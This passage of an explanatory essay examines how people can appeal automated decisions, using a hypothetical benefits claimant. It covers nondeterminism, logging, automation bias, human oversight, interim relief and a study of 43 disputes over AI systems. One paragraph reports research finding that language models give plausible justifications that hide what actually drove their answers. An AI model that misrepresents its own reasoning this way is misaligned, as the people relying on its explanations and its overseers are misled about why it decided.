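Turning the randomness off doesn't entirely solve this. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes how the numbers round. The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. A deployer can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts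 the slower speed.

The model may also change between the decision and the appeal. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart and found that accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Developers now commonly offer dated versions that stay fixed, but they eventually retire them. Colorado will require developers to tell deployers about any update likely to affect results materially, though developers will initially decide which updates qualify. It will also let a rejected person ask for the version number.

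For these systems, the case record has to include the exact version and settings, the full instructions, every document the model received, and the complete answer. With those, an expert can run Ines's letter again. If 38 runs out of 100 recommend stopping her payment, she can argue that the city left her rent to chance. If the developer has retired the model, she can't make that argument and has only the log. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That would make such a test possible in principle, but Anthropic didn't promise to run one for people like Ines.

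A model's stated reasons are a poor record of how it reached a result. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. An official who pastes such a justification into a letter has recorded a reason at the time, but that reason may have had little to do with the result.

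### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Keeping detailed logs for years means holding sensitive data about people who will never appeal. But deleting the data can make bias hard to check, as it did with the police cameras in Cardiff. A city could reduce both problems by keeping full records of adverse decisions and a small, well-protected random sample of the rest. The city would then know how the software treats people it doesn't flag, without keeping a permanent file on everyone.

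Security is a fair reason to keep some things from the public, such as the exact pattern that triggers a fraud flag. Colorado lets deployers withhold information that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes. Courts can protect such information, and trade secrets, by letting only the lawyers and experts see a document, or by appointing their own expert to examine the system and report back. In Houston, the teachers' expert read the code and still couldn't reproduce a score, which suggests that reading code isn't enough. A court's expert should be able to run the system on the appellant's data.

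When a protective order seals the records, other people harmed by the same system can't use what one appeal uncovers. If Ines's lawyer learns that the software is wrong about 40 per cent of people with two surnames but may not disclose it, each neighbour who appeals has to establish the error again, much as Australians did while the tribunal's Robodebt rulings stayed private. A judge can usually avoid this by sealing the code and the personal data but publishing the error rates.

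Storage is too cheap to be a good reason for not keeping records. If the city scores 100,000 claims a month and keeps 50 kilobytes on each, a year's records take up 60 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Testing the software on different groups and paying staff to find and redact files cost much more. A small deployer could reasonably leave most of the testing to the vendor, which can do it once for all its customers.

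Record-keeping rules achieve little if a deployer is better off losing the records. American federal judges may presume that missing electronic evidence was unfavourable only if a party destroyed it to deprive the other side of it, so routine deletion usually doesn't allow that presumption. The EU's new product liability rules are tougher, because a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, including software, but they cover harms such as injury and property damage, not stopped benefit payments.

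Appeals Centre Europe goes furthest, since it can rule for the user when a platform sends nothing. Under a similar rule, the city would have to repay everyone whose file it couldn't produce. That would make it look after its files, but if it lost all 4,000, it would also pay 3,000 people who weren't entitled to the money. It would be fairer to make the city prove its case some other way, such as with payroll records from the bakery, and to restore the payment if it can't.

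Missing test results don't show whether the software is good or bad, but a reviewer can still hold the failure to test against the deployer, as the Court of Appeal did with South Wales Police.

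## What must a reviewer be able to do for an appeal to matter?

Even a reviewer who has all the city's records may not help Ines. He might simply agree with the software. Her landlord might evict her before the reviewer decides. Or the reviewer might conclude that the software is unfit for use but have the power only to restore her payment.

### Do reviewers correct the software or copy it?

An appeal is pointless if the reviewer would agree with the software whatever the file contained. Researchers usually study this by giving people advice from an AI and measuring how often they follow bad advice.

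Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose which job candidates to interview. In each trial, participants picked three of five candidates, four of whom were equally well qualified. Names and affiliations signalled each candidate's race. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the advice came from a simulated, severely biased AI, they picked its preferred candidates about 90 per cent of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Even people who thought the advice was poor could be swayed by it.

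Professionals also failed to filter out bad advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one, and followed it in 55 per cent of cases, whichever AI it came from. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025).

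The results are more encouraging when experts do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who earn more by working faster, while the other four all tested experts on familiar tasks.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on real admissions decisions for 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models gave different scores to 73 per cent of the applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. Among these applicants, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.21). But only about 4 per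 cent got in when officers saw the lower score, and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 1.1 points, so the experiment can't rule out that the higher score raised an applicant's chances by a quarter.

Experts who override an algorithm's score can reduce racial disparities or widen them. Lee and colleagues describe call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports about children to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, and the screeners' judgement narrowed it to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, however, judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

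None of these experiments tested an appeal, in which the person affected tells the reviewer what went wrong. Reviewers would probably do better with that information. The officer who spent 40 seconds on Ines's file saw a fraud score and some bakery earnings, but a reviewer hearing her appeal would also have her payslips.

Reviewers may struggle most with a good system, because the errors it still makes are hard to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people removed many false face recognition matches, but caught them less effectively as the software's settings became stricter. Suppose a loose setting produces 1,000 false matches and reviewers catch 70 per cent, while a strict one produces 100 and they catch 40 per cent. The strict setting leaves 60 people wrongly matched instead of 300, but reviewers are twice as likely to confirm each false match it produces.

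It is hard to prove that a particular reviewer deferred to the software. Huang and Grote note that someone contesting a human decision made with AI advice also needs to know how the human used the advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now, partly because the court would need to know what an unbiased decision would have been.

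A deployer could get better evidence of whether human review is meaningful by planting errors. If the city added 50 files to an officer's queue that contained somebody else's earnings, and he confirmed 45 of them, his review would not be meaningful. The city could also have appeal reviewers write down a provisional answer before they see the score.

### Does human oversight make bad systems look acceptable?

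In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He thinks the usual faith in human review therefore does harm, because the promise of oversight makes faulty software easier to defend and lets agencies and vendors blame frontline staff when it fails.

Green had tested this in a 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen, in which participants read pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Pi and colleagues recount an example of the blame-shifting. After a false facial recognition match, Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant, and their chief attributed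 the arrest to "poor investigative work".

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* takes a milder but fairly close position, arguing that the law should require tests of oversight. It accepts that oversight often fails, citing an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation, but it also cites child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's errors.

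Another reply is that removing the human can make decisions worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a comparison in which a pretrial tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, but also a study in which an algorithm would have outperformed judges. So the value of a human reviewer has to be measured for each system.

Green's critique also applies to appeals. If the city can answer every complaint about its software by pointing to an appeals office that can only restore individual payments, the office protects the software more than the claimants. Critics would have less reason to dismiss the office as mere cover if its reviewers could also challenge the software.

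### Could an AI system hear the appeal first?

Human review is slow, so agencies will be tempted to let an AI system look at appeals first. The evidence supports using AI to help people find mistakes, which is different from letting it refuse appeals.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who review debt cases in which the debtor never responded. The reviewers check whether the creditor has met each legal requirement, and the assistant cites the relevant evidence. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 per cent, and cut their time by more than a quarter. They also made 48 per cent fewer errors about the debtor's address, which matters because someone whose papers went to an old address may not know about the case.

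In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), researchers simulated the use of AI to find mistakes in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. They assumed that the AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it could detect and that staff successfully correct 80 per cent of the real errors it flags. Together those figures mean that 64 per cent of detectable errors get fixed:

$$0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.64$$

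Making either the AI or the staff perfect would raise this to 80 per cent. With either change, 21 jurisdictions met the simulation's target with AI review alone, and 27 did when staff also did ordinary reviews. The ordinary reviews help because the AI cannot detect some errors, however well it works. These are assumptions rather than measurements, but they show why money spent on better AI can be wasted if nobody has time to act on its flags.

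A cautious city could let the AI grant appeals but not refuse them. A person would consider any appeal the AI didn't grant. If the AI found that the bakery's records had a different tax number, Ines would be paid that day. The AI would need a source of evidence other than the file that misled the fraud software, or it would repeat the mistake.

### Do appeals make a system seem fairer?

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, 2020) describes an early experiment that tested several ways of appealing against Facebook's moderation decisions. None of them made the process seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or gave people a greater sense of control. Participants often used a form meant for one post to contest the deployment itself, objecting to automation or to Facebook's inconsistency.

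Later research is more favourable. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) reports a 267-participant experiment on loan applications. Being able to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed, but human oversight of the system had no clear effect. A follow-up study, however, found that human intervention made decisions seem fairer. Her interviews also suggest that people contest decisions with help from officials and others.

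In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hypothetical hiring systems, eight times each. The researchers varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would pick a system.

| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
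|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides among applicants the AI has passed | 25.7 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can choose a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

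Wang and colleagues found that people valued an appeal about as much in a system that wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants as in one that wrongly rejects 10 per cent. If people valued appeals only for correcting errors, they should have valued an appeal more in the system with more errors. The researchers think people may also value the respect that an appeal shows them, but they can't rule out that people trust appeals less when a system makes more mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals were free and took no time.

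The bias audit was the least popular feature on the list, but it is the only one that examines the whole system's results for different groups, and it comes closest to what an appeal against deployment requires. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to the powers a reviewer needs, and an employer could please applicants with an appeal process that rarely changes anything.

### Stopping the harm while the appeal is pending

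If Ines loses her flat in the third month of her appeal, winning in the sixth won't get it back. The simplest protection is to keep paying her until the appeal is decided. In the United States, Medicaid recipients who ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep their care until the ruling, although the state may ask for the money back if they lose. In Germany, an objection to an official decision normally suspends it automatically, with exceptions for matters such as taxes and urgent police orders. Either rule applies only to people who appeal, which limits its cost.

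Suspending the whole system is harder. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), someone who asks an American federal judge for a preliminary injunction must show that:

- she is likely to win;
- she will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardship favours her;
- the order is in the public interest.

English judges deciding whether to grant an interim order start from *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975). They ask whether there is a serious question to try, whether money could later make up for the harm, and which side would suffer more if that decision turned out to be wrong. In cases against public bodies, they also consider the public interest in letting officials do their work.

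A judge in either country may ask the claimant to promise or deposit money to cover the other side's losses if the claim eventually fails. Few people on housing benefit could afford that, though judges can reduce or waive the requirement. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court also held that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, so an American lawyer who wants to stop software for everyone will now often need a class action.

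Even a court-ordered suspension may be short. In 2022 a judge suspended facial recognition on the São Paulo metro after consumer groups sued. That October, another court overturned the suspension because of a public security exemption in Brazil's data protection law, according to Pi and colleagues.

The cost of a mistake each way depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose Ines's appeal will take six months, in which the software would stop 2,000 payments. An honest claimant who loses her payment suffers $2,400 of harm that a later refund can't repair, such as fees and debts. If the city suspends the software, it pays each person who isn't entitled $600 that it never recovers. Let $e$ be the share of stops that are wrong. Suspension does more good than harm if

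$$2400e > 600(1-e)$$

which is true when $e$ is above 20 per cent.

At an error rate of 25 per cent, suspension prevents $1.2 million of harm to 500 honest people and costs the city $900,000. At 10 per cent, it prevents $480,000 of harm to 200 people and costs the city $1.08 million. The judge won't know the rate at the start, but she could order a random audit to estimate it.

The city could also keep the fraud flags but continue each payment for a week while an officer phones the claimant. This partial suspension is worthwhile once more than about 15 per cent of stops are wrong, assuming the same costs and success rate as in the *Mathews* example. It would therefore help in some cases where switching the software off would be too costly.

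Sometimes suspending a system would endanger people. Suppose a hospital's software misses some cases of a dangerous infection but finds others earlier than doctors do. A patient harmed by a missed case may have a strong appeal, but switching the software off could kill someone else. The reviewer could instead let the software keep raising alarms while forbidding staff to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that a patient is well.

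### Orders that change the system

The remedy should match the fault. If a clerk mistyped Ines's name, the city can correct her file and compensate her. If the software matches people by name alone, the city should also reopen every case matched that way and start matching by tax number. Withdrawing the software is appropriate if no affordable change would work or if the city refuses to make one.

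The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, obtained one of the strongest orders of this kind against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that the company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it and that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them or called the police, and they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

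In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to an order that barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The order also made it delete the images it had collected and any models built from them, so that it couldn't bring back a system based on the same faulty data. It also imposed a duty that few appellants can get. If Rite Aid later used another automated biometric system, it would have to notify the people affected, investigate their complaints, and stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks.

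Yet the order gave no money to the customers Rite Aid had wrongly accused. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. The company was already bankrupt when it settled. It filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last shops that October, while the ban was still in force.

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, changed its service without a court order. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had been talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide, and his mother sued the company that October. More families sued in December, and the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation. The company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the mother's case go ahead.

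In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. It initially limited these chats to two hours a day, and those users could still use other features, such as making videos. The change came before any of the families' cases had been resolved. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle the mother's case and several others on undisclosed terms.

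The change reached far more teenagers than a ruling for one family would have, and sooner. But the company chose to make it and could reverse it, and the restriction works only if the age checks work. A reviewer's order could have set how long the restriction lasts and required outside tests of the age checks.

Orders also need enforcement. In March 2025, the federal court in Idaho found the state in contempt over its care formula and appointed a special master, an outsider who oversees compliance. For faults that don't justify a lawsuit, Abiri proposes scheduled reviews of a system's rules and a procedure for submitting petitions to change them, which must be answered.

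### Forty-three disputes over AI systems

Pi and colleagues studied how organisations respond when people demand such changes. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and added cases from the news and two earlier studies. This gave them 87 candidates. They kept those that included a specific demand, and stopped at 43, when further cases revealed nothing new. Three researchers classified the cases from public documents, and discussed the 12 they disagreed on until they agreed.

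Public-interest groups took part in 31 of the cases, affected individuals in 26, unions and other professional groups in 14, and regulators in 12. Affected individuals acted alone in only two cases. In one, Jake Moffatt won compensation from Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed him about a fare. In the other, an individual sued McDonald's over voice recordings at a drive-through restaurant, and the case ended without any change.

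Pi and colleagues found six kinds of response. The table's last column lists a power that might help a reviewer deal with each.

| Response | Example | Useful power for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions | Hold the deployer liable for its system |
| Deny or play down the harm | An American eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing her complaint about its chatbot | Collect evidence independently |
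| Restrict challenges | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it | Rule on whether the case can proceed |
| Defend the system | Boris Johnson called the A-level grading algorithm "robust" | Test the system |
| Withhold information | Confidentiality agreements stopped officials in a Missouri town from discussing a planned data centre | Demand documents |
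| Concede a little, or delay | Idaho still hadn't carried out a 2017 settlement by 2026 | Set deadlines and penalties |

Organisations withdrew the system or the disputed feature in 16 of the 43 cases. People received compensation, or got back what they had lost, in only seven. Twelve of the 16 withdrawals brought no recorded remedy for any individual. This is nearly the opposite of Robodebt, where hundreds of people won their own cases while the scheme kept running. Fifteen cases led to wider changes in policy or practice, and six produced only symbolic change or none. (Some cases count more than once.)

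People tended to succeed quickly when the harm was obvious, its source was clear and the organisation had an easy alternative. In December 2020 Stanford's hospital used an algorithm that left frontline doctors out of its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. The doctors protested, and within days the hospital apologised and had people guide the allocation again. Publicity alone was not enough. Google's employees persuaded it not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, but they failed to end its contract with the Israeli government. The terms of that contract prevent Google from withdrawing its services.

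After a win, enforcement matters most. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books got a settlement of at least $1.5 billion and a promise to destroy the pirated copies, because American copyright law let a court award them damages. European regulators fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in Europe. How people frame a complaint can matter too. When Idaho claimed that its care formula was a trade secret, the claimants argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts.

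The study can't show how often challenges succeed. The researchers chose cases for variety and relied on public sources, so someone who complained privately and gave up would not appear in the study. One of the two earlier studies was about why organisations abandon algorithms, which probably inflates the number of withdrawals. The researchers also identified the factors behind success after they knew the outcomes, without comparing otherwise similar disputes.

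Some of the victories are also less complete than the classification implies. The 16 withdrawals include Idaho's care formula, which the state was still using in 2025. The study counts San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city agencies as a reform, but in 2024 voters let the police adopt surveillance tools up to a year before seeking approval. To estimate a real success rate, researchers would need to follow every complaint that one regulator or tribunal received in a year, including those that never made the news, and check several years later whether each system was still running.
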